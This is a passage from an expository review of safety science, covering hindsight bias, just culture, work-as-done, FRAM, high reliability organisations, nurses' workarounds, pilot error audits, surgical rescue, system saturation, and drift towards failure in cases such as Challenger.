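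Many software companies also hold blameless reviews after something breaks. The people involved describe what they did and why, and managers promise not to punish them for an honest account. The group then writes up the conditions that led to the failure and agrees on changes. People are likely to say more if they aren't afraid for their jobs. But everyone still knows the outcome, so hindsight can distort the review even when nobody is blamed.

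There is little evidence that these methods reduce the bias, and some simpler remedies fail. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, while helping them to reconstruct past perspectives "might help". His 1975 results had already shown that telling people to ignore the outcome does little. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which drawing attention to decision-makers' intentions reduced outcome bias. Reconstruction also involves working out what people intended, so this result is encouraging, but the experiment did not test accident investigations.

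Hiding the outcome from reviewers is the most reliable way to keep it from biasing them. In Plaum and colleagues' abdominal pain case, 84% of the doctors who weren't told the outcome approved of the care, compared with 44% of those who knew it had ended badly. A hospital could hide the outcome in routine reviews by removing the last page of the file. This won't work for a disaster that has been on the news, or for an investigator who has to explain an explosion and so needs to know that it happened.

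### When the danger was known

Talk of hindsight can also protect people who deserve blame. In many disasters somebody had described the danger beforehand, as three people had before Three Mile Island. The official inquiry into the *Herald of Free Enterprise* found that captains had asked for lights on the bridge to show whether the bow doors were shut, and that managers had treated the request as a joke. The night before *Challenger* broke up, engineers argued against launching it in the cold. In a 2026 paper, Kroll and colleagues discuss AI risks that people knew about beforehand. If managers can dismiss criticism in all such cases as hindsight, they have little reason to listen to warnings.

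Managers blamed for ignoring a warning can reply that most warnings, like most alarms, are false. An investigator finds the memo whose warning came true but doesn't see the hundreds that came to nothing. *Behind Human Error* opens with a parable in which "enlightened people" move the blame for an accident from an operator to the managers and designers. A small voice reminds them that they have the benefit of hindsight, and they don't know what to say.

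This reply is partly fair, but investigators can check it. They can count how many equally specific warnings the managers received, find out whether this one reached somebody who could act on it, and estimate how much money and effort that would have taken. The warnings before Three Mile Island were specific and easy to act on, and so was the ferry captains' request for indicator lights. Managers should have acted on warnings like these even if they expected most warnings to be wrong.

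In their account of outcome bias, Baron and Hershey say that the outcome is irrelevant to the quality of a decision once the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. A memo that a manager read before the accident is evidence of what the manager knew, so judging the manager by it isn't hindsight. They also say that when nothing else is known, it is reasonable to start by assuming that a bad outcome came from a bad decision, and they give space-shuttle accidents as an example. That is a good reason to open an inquiry, though the inquiry may find that the decision was sound.

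### Just culture

*Just culture* is an attempt to keep people accountable without frightening them out of reporting mistakes. Reason described it in his 1997 book as an atmosphere of trust in which people report safety problems but also know which behaviour is unacceptable. Many hospitals use a version by the engineer and lawyer David Marx, in which managers are supposed to respond to the kind of behaviour, regardless of how much harm it caused. They console someone who made an honest slip, coach someone who took a risk without recognising it or while believing it was justified, and punish someone who knowingly took a serious and unjustifiable risk.

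To judge whether a person was at fault, Reason recommends a substitution test, which asks whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual achieves little. But the people who apply the test usually know how things turned out. The anaesthetists in Caplan and colleagues' study were judging their own profession's standards, and their ratings still differed by about 30 points depending on the outcome. Aiyer and colleagues asked participants whether most people would have gone ahead with the bypass operation, which is almost the substitution test. Agreement averaged 4.04 out of 5 after a success and 3.78 after a failure. The difference is small, but it suggests that hospitals should ask colleagues before telling them the outcome.

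Courts do not follow these rules. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for manslaughter, after an earthquake in L'Aquila killed about 300 people. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016) treats the verdict as a case of hindsight bias. Prosecutors had argued that the experts gave the public false reassurance, which is a better charge than failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. Even so, a hospital's promise not to punish honest mistakes protects a nurse less if a prosecutor can ignore it.

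Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, objects that who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour matters more than where it lies. Managers usually draw it, and they have an interest in where the investigation stops. He prefers a restorative approach, which means finding out who has been hurt, what they need, and whose job it is to provide it. This includes patients and families in the process, but it doesn't settle what to do with someone who keeps taking serious risks.

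Just culture is stricter than it sounds if taken literally. A hospital that judges behaviour and not luck has to treat the nurse who ignored a real alarm the same as her colleagues who ignored hundreds of false ones. It also has to ask the manager who received the alarm records why 995 in 1,000 alarms were still false.

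## What do frontline workers do that keeps a system safe?

Cook claims that people create safety. To check this, researchers have to find out what staff do on nights when every patient is fine, because accident investigations reveal little about those nights. Their work often differs from what the procedures describe.

Resilience engineers distinguish work-as-imagined from work-as-done. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, defines work-as-imagined as the assumptions, stated or not, that people have about how they or others should work. Work-as-done is how people actually work, either on one occasion or routinely. The distinction goes back to French ergonomists of the 1950s.

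Managers have to imagine how work will be done in order to write procedures, plan rosters and buy equipment. They go wrong mostly by assuming conditions that don't hold. A procedure for giving a drug may assume that the drug is in the cupboard, that the patient's wristband will scan and that nobody will interrupt the nurse. A chip factory can keep conditions close to what its procedures assume, because even small deviations there are expensive enough to justify tight control. Hollnagel thinks most industries can't control conditions that tightly, and perhaps shouldn't.

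People also imagine how their own work will go, but they soon notice when the day isn't going to plan. Those who plan work for others, months ahead and in another building, may never find out. Close colleagues can also misjudge each other's work. McNab, Freestone and colleagues (2018) interviewed staff in one Scottish health region for *Participatory design of an improvement intervention for the primary care management of possible sepsis*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its early symptoms are vague. Family doctors generally believed that their receptionists could spot a patient who needed to be seen urgently, but one receptionist said she might not recognise sepsis, because fever and sickness "could be anything".

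Hollnagel wants managers to learn what shapes the work and to keep its variation within acceptable limits. He opposes forcing people to follow the procedure, but also rewriting it to match whatever they do, since conditions will change again. Somebody still has to decide which limits are acceptable, which Leveson would say is the hard part.

### Efficiency and thoroughness

In his 2009 book *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel argues that much of the gap comes from an *efficiency-thoroughness trade-off*. People rarely have the time and resources to be both as quick and as careful as their job demands, so they trade some of one for more of the other.

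A doctor in the Scottish study described visiting a shaky patient who was having chemotherapy. He knew at once that the man had to go to hospital. He took the man's temperature and pulse but skipped the other measurements because they wouldn't have changed his decision. This saved time and got the patient to hospital sooner. But hospital staff use the measurements he skipped to judge how ill a new arrival is, and McNab and colleagues found that doctors in the community did not fully appreciate this.

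The doctor's choice makes sense when being thorough takes up his time but benefits somebody else. If the extra measurements take two minutes per patient and he sees 30 patients a day, he spends an hour a day on them, while the hospital benefits only from the measurements of the few patients he sends there.

It is less clear how common this is. McNab and colleagues checked whether doctors had recorded six signs: temperature, pulse, blood pressure, oxygen level, breathing rate and consciousness. Their figures for outside office hours can't all be right, because the same table reports complete records for 32 of 50 patients sent to hospital with an infection but a breathing rate for only 31 of them. If the 32 were correct, it would fit the doctor's story well, since only 10 of 29 patients with suspected sepsis had complete records. During office hours, the difference went slightly the other way,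 with complete records for 11 of 76 patients with an infection and 2 of 11 with suspected sepsis.

The trade-off is also hard to test as a general principle. Almost any action looks like a trade-off afterwards, and the same shortcut seems efficient or careless depending on whether it worked. The idea is more useful as a prompt to ask who saves the time and who takes the risk.

### Mapping work with FRAM

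Hollnagel's *Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, or FRAM, is a way to map work-as-done. Analysts start by asking the people who do the work which activities, or *functions*, they need to do to get a result. They then describe each function by six aspects. McNab and colleagues give the example of a doctor assessing a patient.

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it changes | The patient arrives at the consulting room |
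| Output | What comes out of it | A completed assessment |
| Precondition | What must be true before it can start | Someone has booked an appointment |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | A thermometer and a stethoscope |
| Control | What guides or monitors it | A guideline |
| Time | Any limit on time | A ten-minute consultation |

Next, the analysts link the functions. Booking produces an appointment, which is a precondition of the assessment, so they draw a line from booking to assessment. They also record how each output varies in practice, in timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and in precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise).

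Finally, the analysts choose a set of conditions, such as a busy Monday or a past accident, and trace how the variations combine. *Functional resonance* means that variation in several functions adds up to a large, unexpected effect, good or bad. The analysts can then decide which variation to reduce, or test a proposed change on the map before anyone makes it.

McNab and colleagues built their map from patient records and 15 interviews with 22 people. It has 14 main functions, all of which varied in their output. One of them, recording the patient's signs, feeds into four others: the decision to admit, the call to the hospital, the transfer and the hospital's assessment.

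The interviews give enough detail to imagine how one patient's care could go wrong. A receptionist with a queue at her desk books an ordinary appointment. The doctor takes two of the six measurements and, because the patient seems fairly stable, orders an ambulance to come within the hour. On the phone to the hospital, the doctor describes the symptoms but doesn't say "sepsis", the word that would prompt the emergency team to prepare. Each step is reasonable or at least understandable, but the patient arrives late and the team isn't ready.

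A group of six local staff used the map to choose improvements. They decided that hospital staff who take the doctor's call should always ask for all six signs. They also planned a trial in which community nurses would use a score based on the signs. The map showed that the nurses would first need thermometers and oxygen monitors, which they didn't carry. The group also asked for a new electronic form, because doctors working out of hours were filling in the old one back in the car, too late for its advice to help.

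Roland (2018), in *Guideline developers are not the only experts*, points out that experienced doctors safely send some patients home without measuring all their signs. A simple rule that every doctor must record every sign would catch some cases of sepsis that doctors miss, but it would also send healthy people to hospital because of one odd reading. Managers who want to ban the shortcut need to know how large each effect is.

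FRAM describes variation in words and gives no probabilities. McNab and colleagues' study ended once the changes were designed, so it doesn't show whether patients did better. Its finding that all 14 functions varied isn't very informative, because it's hard to think of any human work that doesn't vary. FRAM is useful for finding mismatches that people can then check, like the one between the doctors and their receptionists.

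### Four kinds of adaptation

Cook listed four ways staff adapt a system to keep it productive and safe. One is to shift resources to where they expect to need them, as the nurse did when she moved her sickest patients next to the desk. Cook and Long (2021), in *Building and revising adaptive capacity sharing for technical incident response*, studied a larger example at a software company.

The company had been through a run of serious failures. Each team had an engineer on call for its own part of the system, but that didn't work when several failures overlapped and nobody could tell where they came from. So eight experienced engineers and managers from different teams set up a rota. For one week in eight, each was available to help anyone in the company with a severe or long failure, and scheduled only work that they could interrupt. The rota let teams lend each other *adaptive capacity*,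 the reserve of time, people, skill and options for dealing with surprises.

The engineers then had to adapt the rota itself. People dealing with a failure called for help late or not at all, because they were absorbed in the problem or too confident. A member of the group therefore wrote a program that paged the expert automatically. Later, members began to drop out, which left the others on call more often. The company responded with training, financial incentives and limits on how long anyone served.

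*On adaptive capacity in incident response* (Cook, Long and Allspaw, 2021) reports that the company solved some failures faster and that senior engineers lost less time to interruptions. It gives no figures for either, and two of its three authors had written the original study. Adding helpers can also make things worse, because people who are already overloaded have to brief and coordinate with them. An article in ACM Queue warns that this extra work can overwhelm responders when a failure develops quickly.

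Staff can also reduce exposure to danger. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier's commanders can delay or cancel flights in bad weather. They lose some training but avoid the most dangerous landings.

Cook's third kind of adaptation is keeping a way to retreat or recover if something goes wrong. Pilots load extra fuel when the weather at their destination looks doubtful, and they talk through a second runway in case air traffic control changes the first at short notice. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) lists both as common techniques among airline crews.

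Finally, frontline workers watch for early signs of trouble. Pilots turn on the weather radar early. A nurse on Scotland's health advice line told McNab and colleagues that she used to stick to the computer's list of questions, but now also asks callers to hold the phone near the patient so she can hear the breathing.

Leveson could fairly argue that some of these examples support her view. Airlines teach pilots to plan for a second runway, and the commander who cancels a flight has formal authority to do it. In both cases, somebody designed the option into the system before anyone needed it. The software engineers' rota and the nurse's way of listening are better examples of safety that came from the people doing the work.

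### High reliability organisations

In the 1980s, the Berkeley group did the best-known field studies of this kind, on American aircraft carriers and with air traffic controllers. Karlene Roberts, a member of the group, proposed that an organisation counts as a high reliability organisation if it could have had a catastrophe on tens of thousands of occasions and didn't.

An aircraft carrier is formally a strict hierarchy. La Porte and Consolini reported in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) that when the work sped up, decisions moved to whoever had the relevant skill, whatever their rank, and moved back when things calmed down. Anyone who noticed a problem was responsible for it until they had solved it or found someone who could. When air traffic controllers were very busy, colleagues gathered behind them and helped watch for conflicts. The crews also checked each other's work.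 For example, at least three people controlled the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft.

These are good descriptions of people adapting, and the Berkeley group saw it firsthand, unlike most writers on the subject. But the group chose organisations with good records and had no comparison group, so its studies don't show whether crews on less safe ships also pass decisions to whoever has the skill.

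Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) raise a different objection in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that reliability is unusually easy to achieve on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control. The technology is stable and well understood, and carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. La Porte and Consolini also observed carriers in peacetime, when launching and landing aircraft safely was the main goal and the Navy was free to slow down. By contrast, NASA's Space Shuttle flew under shifting budgets and heavy pressure to launch, with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems among its roughly 4,000 most critical components. Dulac and colleagues argue that habits from a carrier could be dangerous in such a system, because someone who takes charge of a problem alone may not know how the solution affects everyone else.

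La Porte had answered similar criticism in 1994, in *A Strawman Speaks Up*. He said the group had set out to describe how these organisations work, and had not offered a recipe for safety. The setting was also less stable than it looks, because the carriers' crews changed all the time, even though their technology changed slowly. Every ship was constantly training beginners to do dangerous work.

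Dulac and colleagues also overstate parts of their case. They quote La Porte and Consolini's claim that people in these organisations have "nearly full knowledge" of the technology, then treat this as perfect knowledge. They admit they found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in war and peace, and instead offer two incidents as evidence that combat makes a difference: the grounding of the USS *Enterprise* and the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes*. But the *Enterprise* ran aground in San Francisco Bay on its way home, and the *Vincennes* was a cruiser, not a carrier. They also describe carriers as safe because they are simple, a few paragraphs after saying that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate.

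Their main point holds despite these mistakes. Unlike a busy emergency department, a carrier can stop work when conditions get bad, so what keeps it safe may not be enough for a hospital. The objection limits how far the Berkeley findings extend, but it gives no reason to doubt that the crews adapted or that adapting helped them.

### Nurses' workarounds

A *workaround* is a more awkward kind of adaptation, in which a worker departs from the official procedure to get the work done. Researchers have studied workarounds extensively in hospitals. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* (Debono, Greenfield and colleagues, 2013) reviews 58 studies of them, half from the United States.

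Some of the workarounds are easy to sympathise with. One electronic prescribing system made orders to start and stop a drug look so similar that nurses began stamping "STOP" on a paper chart. Other nurses gave a medicine early because otherwise the patient would have got it four hours late. When a wristband wouldn't scan, or the trolley was too much trouble to wheel into the room, nurses typed the patient's seven-digit number. The usual causes were too few staff, missing equipment, and technology that didn't fit the way nurses worked. Some nurses also used workarounds because they didn't want to look incompetent or bother a doctor.

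None of the 58 studies measured a benefit to patient safety from workarounds, though some suggested one. One study found that nurses who skipped identity checks made more errors with intravenous drugs. The review doesn't support the claim that workarounds make patients safer on the whole, but it doesn't rule out benefits either, because hardly anyone had tried to measure them and an accident that a workaround prevented leaves no record. Researchers could test some of the benefits directly, for example by comparing how often patients get urgent drugs late on wards where nurses do and don't use a particular workaround.

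A later study by the same research group shows why researchers need to watch nurses work as well as ask them about it. For *I know I shouldn't but …*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) mapped the official process for giving medicines at each of two Australian hospitals. They then watched all or part of 91 shifts on six wards and noted where nurses departed from that process. The researchers routinely saw workarounds, although some nurses said they didn't use or tolerate them. Many were torn, because they thought a good nurse finds a way to get patients their medicine, but also that breaking the rules was unsafe for the patient and for themselves. A manager who relies on surveys or incident reports will therefore probably overestimate how closely staff follow the rules.

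### How many errors pilots catch

Airlines have much better numbers, because observers have sat in the cockpit on ordinary flights for decades and written down what went wrong. Airlines promise pilots that nobody will punish them for what the observer sees, since otherwise crews would be on their best behaviour. Merritt and Klinect summarise observations from more than 4,500 flights at 25 airlines.

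Threats are problems that come from outside the crew, such as bad weather, a late change of runway or a faulty instrument, while errors are the crew's own mistakes. The average flight had 4.2 threats, and only 3% of flights had none. Crews managed 90% of the threats successfully, meaning that the threat didn't contribute to an error by the crew. That 90% includes any thunderstorm that would have caused no trouble whatever the pilots did, so it is weaker evidence for adaptation than it sounds.

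About 80% of the flights had at least one error, with an average of three. The crews dealt with about 55% of the errors and missed or ignored the other 45%. About 25% of all errors were mismanaged, meaning that they led to another error or put the aircraft in what the auditors call an undesired state, such as the wrong altitude. Even if the crews had missed or ignored all of the mismanaged errors, that leaves about 20% of all errors that got no response and had no consequences.

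Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, looked more closely at fewer flights. Berman observed 60 flights and recorded every deviation from procedure, however small. He counted 899, about 15 per flight, and the crews caught or discussed only 18% of them. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of the deviations had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. If those flights were typical, at least 71% of all the deviations went uncaught and still had no other visible effect.

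The share of errors that crews catch depends heavily on what observers count. It was 36% in an earlier airline audit and 63% in a simulator study. Dismukes and Berman think their figure is lower partly because they included trivial deviations. The most common monitoring deviation was a late or missing call of "one thousand to go" before the aircraft levelled off. When pilots forgot the call, the autopilot still levelled off at the right altitude.

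Overlapping defences did more to keep these flights safe than the crews' corrections did. This supports Cook's claim that most faults do no harm alone, but it gives less support to his claim about people. But the total understates what pilots contribute, because they were much better at catching some errors than others. Someone caught 25 of 33 failures of coordination with air traffic control and 32 of 62 wrongly configured systems, but only 1 of 113 omitted verifications. People probably notice errors with obvious effects, and some of those errors are dangerous.

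The audits also found that crews who deliberately broke procedures made more unintentional errors. By 2013 the archive held more than 20,000 observations, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Intentionally Noncompliant*. Flights on which the crew never knowingly broke a procedure averaged 2.1 unintentional errors. The average was 3.9 on flights with one deliberate breach and 7.5 on flights with two or more, although all of the flights faced about the same number of threats.

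Breaking rules may cause errors, or careless crews may simply break more rules and make more errors. The method also can't identify breaches that helped, because Merritt and Klinect count deliberate non-compliance as a type of error and define errors as reducing safety margins. A sensible departure from procedure therefore goes into the data as a mistake. For this reason, Dismukes and Berman mostly avoid the word "error" and count deviations instead, which is fairer to crews.

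### Recovery in surgery

Surgery provides the best evidence that recovering from trouble saves lives. In *Variation in Hospital Mortality Associated with Inpatient Surgery*, Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick (2009) studied 84,730 patients who had general or vascular operations in the United States. They divided the hospitals into five groups by death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were. In the worst group, 6.9% of patients died, compared with 3.5% in the best.

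Major complications, such as bleeding or pneumonia, were only slightly more common in the worst hospitals (18.2% of patients) than in the best (16.2%). But patients who had a major complication were much more likely to die in the worst hospitals (21.4%) than in the best (12.5%).

For every 1,000 patients, the worst hospitals had 182 with major complications, of whom about 39 died. The best had 162, of whom about 20 died. If the worst hospitals had kept their complication rate but rescued patients as well as the best, these deaths would have fallen from 39 to 23. If they had matched only the best hospitals' complication rate, these deaths would have fallen to 35. So rescue accounts for most of the gap in deaths after major complications.

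Differences in rescue don't clearly account for the whole gap in deaths, which was 34 per 1,000 patients. If the published rates can be multiplied together, about 15 of those 34 deaths were among patients with no major complication on record. Few people die after an operation without a major complication, so hospitals may have missed some complications or recorded them differently. Luck also matters, because ranking hospitals by deaths puts some unlucky ones at the bottom. A hospital where unusually many patients happened to die after a complication will look bad at rescue.

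Even if the difference is entirely real, a hospital can be good at rescue without its staff improvising. More nurses, a bigger intensive care unit and strict rules about when to call a senior doctor would also save more patients after a complication, and Leveson could call these designed controls. The study shows that recovery matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of that recovery came from adaptation.

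In *Human factors and cardiac surgery*, De Leval and colleagues (2000) studied 243 arterial switch operations by 21 surgeons at 16 British centres. The surgeon swaps the two main arteries of a newborn's heart, which had grown in each other's place, and moves the tiny arteries that feed the heart muscle, so there is very little room for error. During each operation, the researchers recorded major events, which could threaten the baby's life, and minor events, which disrupted the work but seemed harmless on their own.

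Both kinds of event were associated with worse results. But when the team compensated for a major event, the baby's risk of death did not clearly rise. This comes close to supporting Cook's claim, because the team dealt with real trouble.

Some babies have hearts that are harder to operate on, and a hard operation can produce both more events and more deaths. The researchers adjusted for the known risks, but they couldn't rule this out completely. Hindsight can also make a team's recovery look better than it was if the person judging whether the team compensated already knows that the baby did well.

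Teams seldom compensated for minor events, and the more of them there were, the more likely the baby was to die. James Reason, one of the researchers, thought that small problems gradually use up a team's ability to cope with a large one. Researchers could test this by checking whether teams recover less often from the same kind of major event when many minor events have come first.

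## When does adaptation run out or make a system less safe?

Reason thought that small problems gradually use up a surgical team's ability to cope with a large one. If he was right, people can run out of adaptive capacity just as hospitals can run out of beds. Adaptation can also make a system less safe while it seems to be working. A shortcut saves time and hurts nobody, so it becomes the normal way to work, and the next shortcut departs from that new norm. A hospital that has run out of capacity needs more slack or less work, but slack alone won't stop shortcuts from accumulating.

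### What resilience means

*Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future* (Woods, 2015) distinguishes four abilities that people call "resilience". *Rebound* is recovery after a shock, as when a ward returns to its routine after a bad night. *Robustness* is the ability to absorb disturbances that somebody planned for, for example by keeping a spare pump. *Graceful extensibility* is the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system beyond what it normally handles. *Sustained adaptability* is the ability to keep adapting for years as equipment, staff and patients change. A hospital can have one of these without the others. For example, spare pumps help when one pump breaks, but not when a software fault stops every pump at once.

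Woods is most interested in graceful extensibility, which he contrasts with brittleness in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018). A brittle system's performance collapses rapidly when events push it past its limits. Woods argues that most systems are more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, because staff compensate for the systems' shortcomings without drawing attention to it.

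Woods's theory assumes that resources are finite and that change never stops. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) sets out the ten statements he bases on these assumptions. Each unit, which can be a person, a team or a whole company, can adapt only so far. Its *capacity for manoeuvre* is how much of that range it has left at a given moment, and a unit with none left is *saturated*. Surprises beyond a unit's range are bound to happen, and no unit can handle all of them alone, so it needs help from its neighbours. Neighbours can also make things worse by protecting their own capacity.

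The nurse who borrowed antibiotics from the ward upstairs was relying on its spare capacity, which works only if that ward isn't short of antibiotics on the same night.

Moerman and colleagues tested Woods's theory against records of the V250, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels. The train entered service on 9 December 2012, after years of delays. The operators withdrew it on 17 January 2013, after one train had lost a base plate because of ice and others kept breaking down. They had no fallback because they had already cancelled the older service. The companies involved had committed to fixed plans and contracts, which made it hard for them to help each other. Most of the theory's ten statements matched the project records, which included a parliamentary inquiry.

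This is weak support, since the researchers chose the V250 because it had failed, and a statement such as "all units have bounds on their adaptive capacity" would fit a successful train equally well. They also counted one finding as a match even though they noted that it reflected traditional risk management, not the risk of saturation that Woods describes. A better test would measure how much adaptive capacity several projects had left while they were still running, then track which ones collapsed.

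### Why full systems collapse suddenly

Queueing theory gives a more precise reason to expect long waits near saturation. Suppose a hospital has one scanner, patients arrive at random and scans vary in length. If the scanner is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the standard single-server formula gives an average wait of *u*/(1 − *u*) scan times. The wait is 1 scan time at 50% use, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. If a scan takes 20 minutes on average, raising use from 80% to 95% allows about 19% more scans but increases the average wait from 80 minutes to more than six hours.

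The formula assumes that patients wait however long it takes. In practice, staff postpone some scans and send some patients elsewhere, which makes the queue shorter than the formula predicts and hides how full the system is.

Hospital beds differ from a single server because a patient can use any free one. Suppose an intensive care unit has 20 beds and patients stay four days on average. The equivalent formula for 20 servers gives an average wait of about six hours at 80% occupancy and three days at 95%. These waits are shorter relative to the length of stay than with a single server, but they increase twelvefold instead of fivefold. Over the same range, the share of new patients who find every bed full rises from about a quarter to about three quarters.

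Critically ill patients can't wait three days, so staff put them in the recovery room or keep them in the emergency department. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes what happens when those places are full too. The title is nuclear power slang for a boiler that has filled completely with water and become hard to control. The crew at Three Mile Island had been trained to avoid much the same condition.

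In one large American hospital, a surgical team finishing a routine operation found that the recovery room had no space for their patient. One patient in the recovery room needed an intensive care bed, but that bed was occupied by someone well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed was occupied by a man who was ready to go home but waiting for a relative to collect him. A delay in collecting one patient could therefore hold up an operating theatre. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks.

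In Perrow's terms, the hospital had gone from loosely to tightly coupled without anyone redesigning it. This is another reason to doubt a chart that gives each industry a single rating for coupling, since even one hospital's coupling can change from month to month.

Cook and Rasmussen point out that as long as a hospital avoids obvious and expensive failures, going solid may also improve its finances, because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients. Managers who see only the finances have little reason to keep beds empty.

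### Three patterns of breakdown

Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, use examples from urban firefighting and crisis management to describe three patterns of failure. In *decompensation*, problems multiply faster than people can respond. Doctors use the same word for a body that can no longer make up for an illness or injury. When a patient is bleeding, their heart beats faster and their blood vessels narrow, which can keep their blood pressure nearly normal until it suddenly drops. Anyone who watches only the blood pressure gets little warning. Similarly, fire commanders who wait until they clearly need more crews may get them too late, because crews take time to arrive. Commanders can avoid this by asking early and keeping some crews in reserve.

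People can also work *at cross-purposes*, each doing what makes sense locally but making things harder for everyone else. Two fire crews spraying water from opposite sides of a building can push the fire towards each other. Cook and Rasmussen found that in a full hospital, a doctor may leave a patient who is ready for the ward in intensive care to keep the bed for someone about to have an operation. Staff may also say that an empty bed is being cleaned, or exaggerate how ill their patients are to get more nurses. These tricks help the staff who use them, but hiding beds keeps the hospital full.

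The third pattern is relying on *outdated models*, which means continuing to use an approach that worked before conditions changed. Woods gives the example of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing during launch. Shuttles hit by foam before had returned safely, so managers under pressure to keep flying discounted the evidence of danger.

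The right remedy depends on which pattern is occurring, because a remedy for one can worsen another. A team that is falling behind may need the freedom to act without asking permission, but giving every ward more freedom would make it easier to hide beds. Somebody has to see all the hospital's beds and have the authority to move patients, which is close to what Leveson means by controlling safety at the system level.

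### Sacrifice decisions

A system close to saturation can still keep a margin of safety if somebody decides to give up output, which resilience engineers call a *sacrifice decision*. Cook and Rasmussen give an example in which the decision came late. Doctors had already anaesthetised a patient who would need an intensive care bed after surgery. They expected a bed to come free, but the patient who was about to leave it got worse, so they cancelled the operation.

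Cancelling was sensible, but the patient had taken the risk of an anaesthetic for nothing. The doctors could have waited for the bed before starting, or the hospital could have booked fewer operations that week. Sacrifices are usually smaller when people make them early, but they are harder to justify because the danger is less certain. As with other safety measures, managers can count what they gave up but can't show what harm they prevented.

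A rule agreed in advance makes it easier to decide to stop. For example, a hospital could require a free intensive care bed before starting any planned operation that needs one. A nurse could then stop an operation by counting beds, without having to persuade a surgeon that her worry is justified. This is adaptation backed by a designed control, like an aircraft carrier commander's authority to cancel flights.

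### How work moves towards the boundary

The doctors started the operation early because doing so had become routine at the hospital. They had found a way to cope with the shortage, and it had usually worked.

In 1997, Rasmussen suggested why such habits spread without anybody wanting more risk. He pictured an organisation's way of working as a point inside three boundaries. The organisation fails financially if the point crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can do if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third. Managers push the point away from financial failure, and staff look for ways to make their work easier. Together they tend to push it towards accidents.

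Nobody knows exactly where accidents begin, so organisations set a limit some distance short of that point. Cook and Rasmussen describe how people cross this limit, by mistake or on purpose, usually without anything bad happening. After enough crossings, the limit seems too cautious and work beyond it becomes normal. A widely publicised accident can move the limit back in one step, but then the pressure to work beyond it starts again.

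Having many defences can make this movement hard to notice. In *The Operations Gradient*, the software engineer Marc Brooker quotes Rasmussen's warning that such defences are "likely to degenerate systematically through time" when pressure to cut costs dominates. Brooker adds that safety can therefore get much worse before any accident happens. For example, a company might lose two of its five defences and still have no accidents.

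Going solid makes a smaller margin more dangerous, so a margin that was wide enough on a hospital's quieter days may be too narrow when every bed is full. A late discharge that would usually hardly change the risk to anyone else can then leave a patient on the operating table with nowhere to go.

Rasmussen's model describes the pressures on an organisation well, but it has no units, so it doesn't predict how fast the organisation will move towards an accident or how close it already is. This movement isn't inevitable. Rasmussen cited evidence that drivers respond to safer roads by driving faster, but Brooker replies that traffic has become much safer since then, and that skiers don't seem to take significantly more risks when they wear helmets. Brooker suggests using regular reports from operators to counter the pressures, because accidents are too rare, too easily forgotten and too hard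 to investigate to guide an organisation on their own.

### *Challenger* and the normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joint, and under the original design hot gas was not supposed to damage them. But after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings.

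In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they had broken them to keep to the schedule. When the O-rings in the booster joints came back damaged, engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, estimated how much erosion a ring could survive. They found that the damage was below that level and counted on the second ring as a backup. They then formally accepted the risk, and the next shuttle came back safely. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people repeatedly judge something unexpected to be acceptable until they come to expect it.

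The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. On the coldest launch so far, with the joint at 53°F, a worrying amount of hot gas had leaked past a ring, and the forecast was much colder. NASA's managers challenged the argument, partly because gas had also leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

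The shuttle's record of 24 safe flights was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the accident, found that estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100, given mostly by engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers', although the two estimates differed by a factor of 1,000.

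### Practical drift and drift into failure

The engineers who worked on *Challenger* knew about the damage and discussed it for years. *Friendly Fire* (2000), by the army officer and organisational researcher Scott Snook, by contrast describes an accident in which groups had changed how they worked without the others realising what this meant. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of an American radar aircraft, who were supposed to be controlling the area, had spoken to the helicopter crews earlier.

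The written orders required fighters to check the zone before other aircraft entered, but Army helicopters often went in first. The helicopter pilots stayed on a radio frequency meant for flights outside the zone, so the fighter pilots didn't hear them. They also used the wrong identification code for the zone, because nobody had made sure they knew the right one. The crew of the radar aircraft considered helicopters less their responsibility than fighters, but none of these problems had led to a disaster before.

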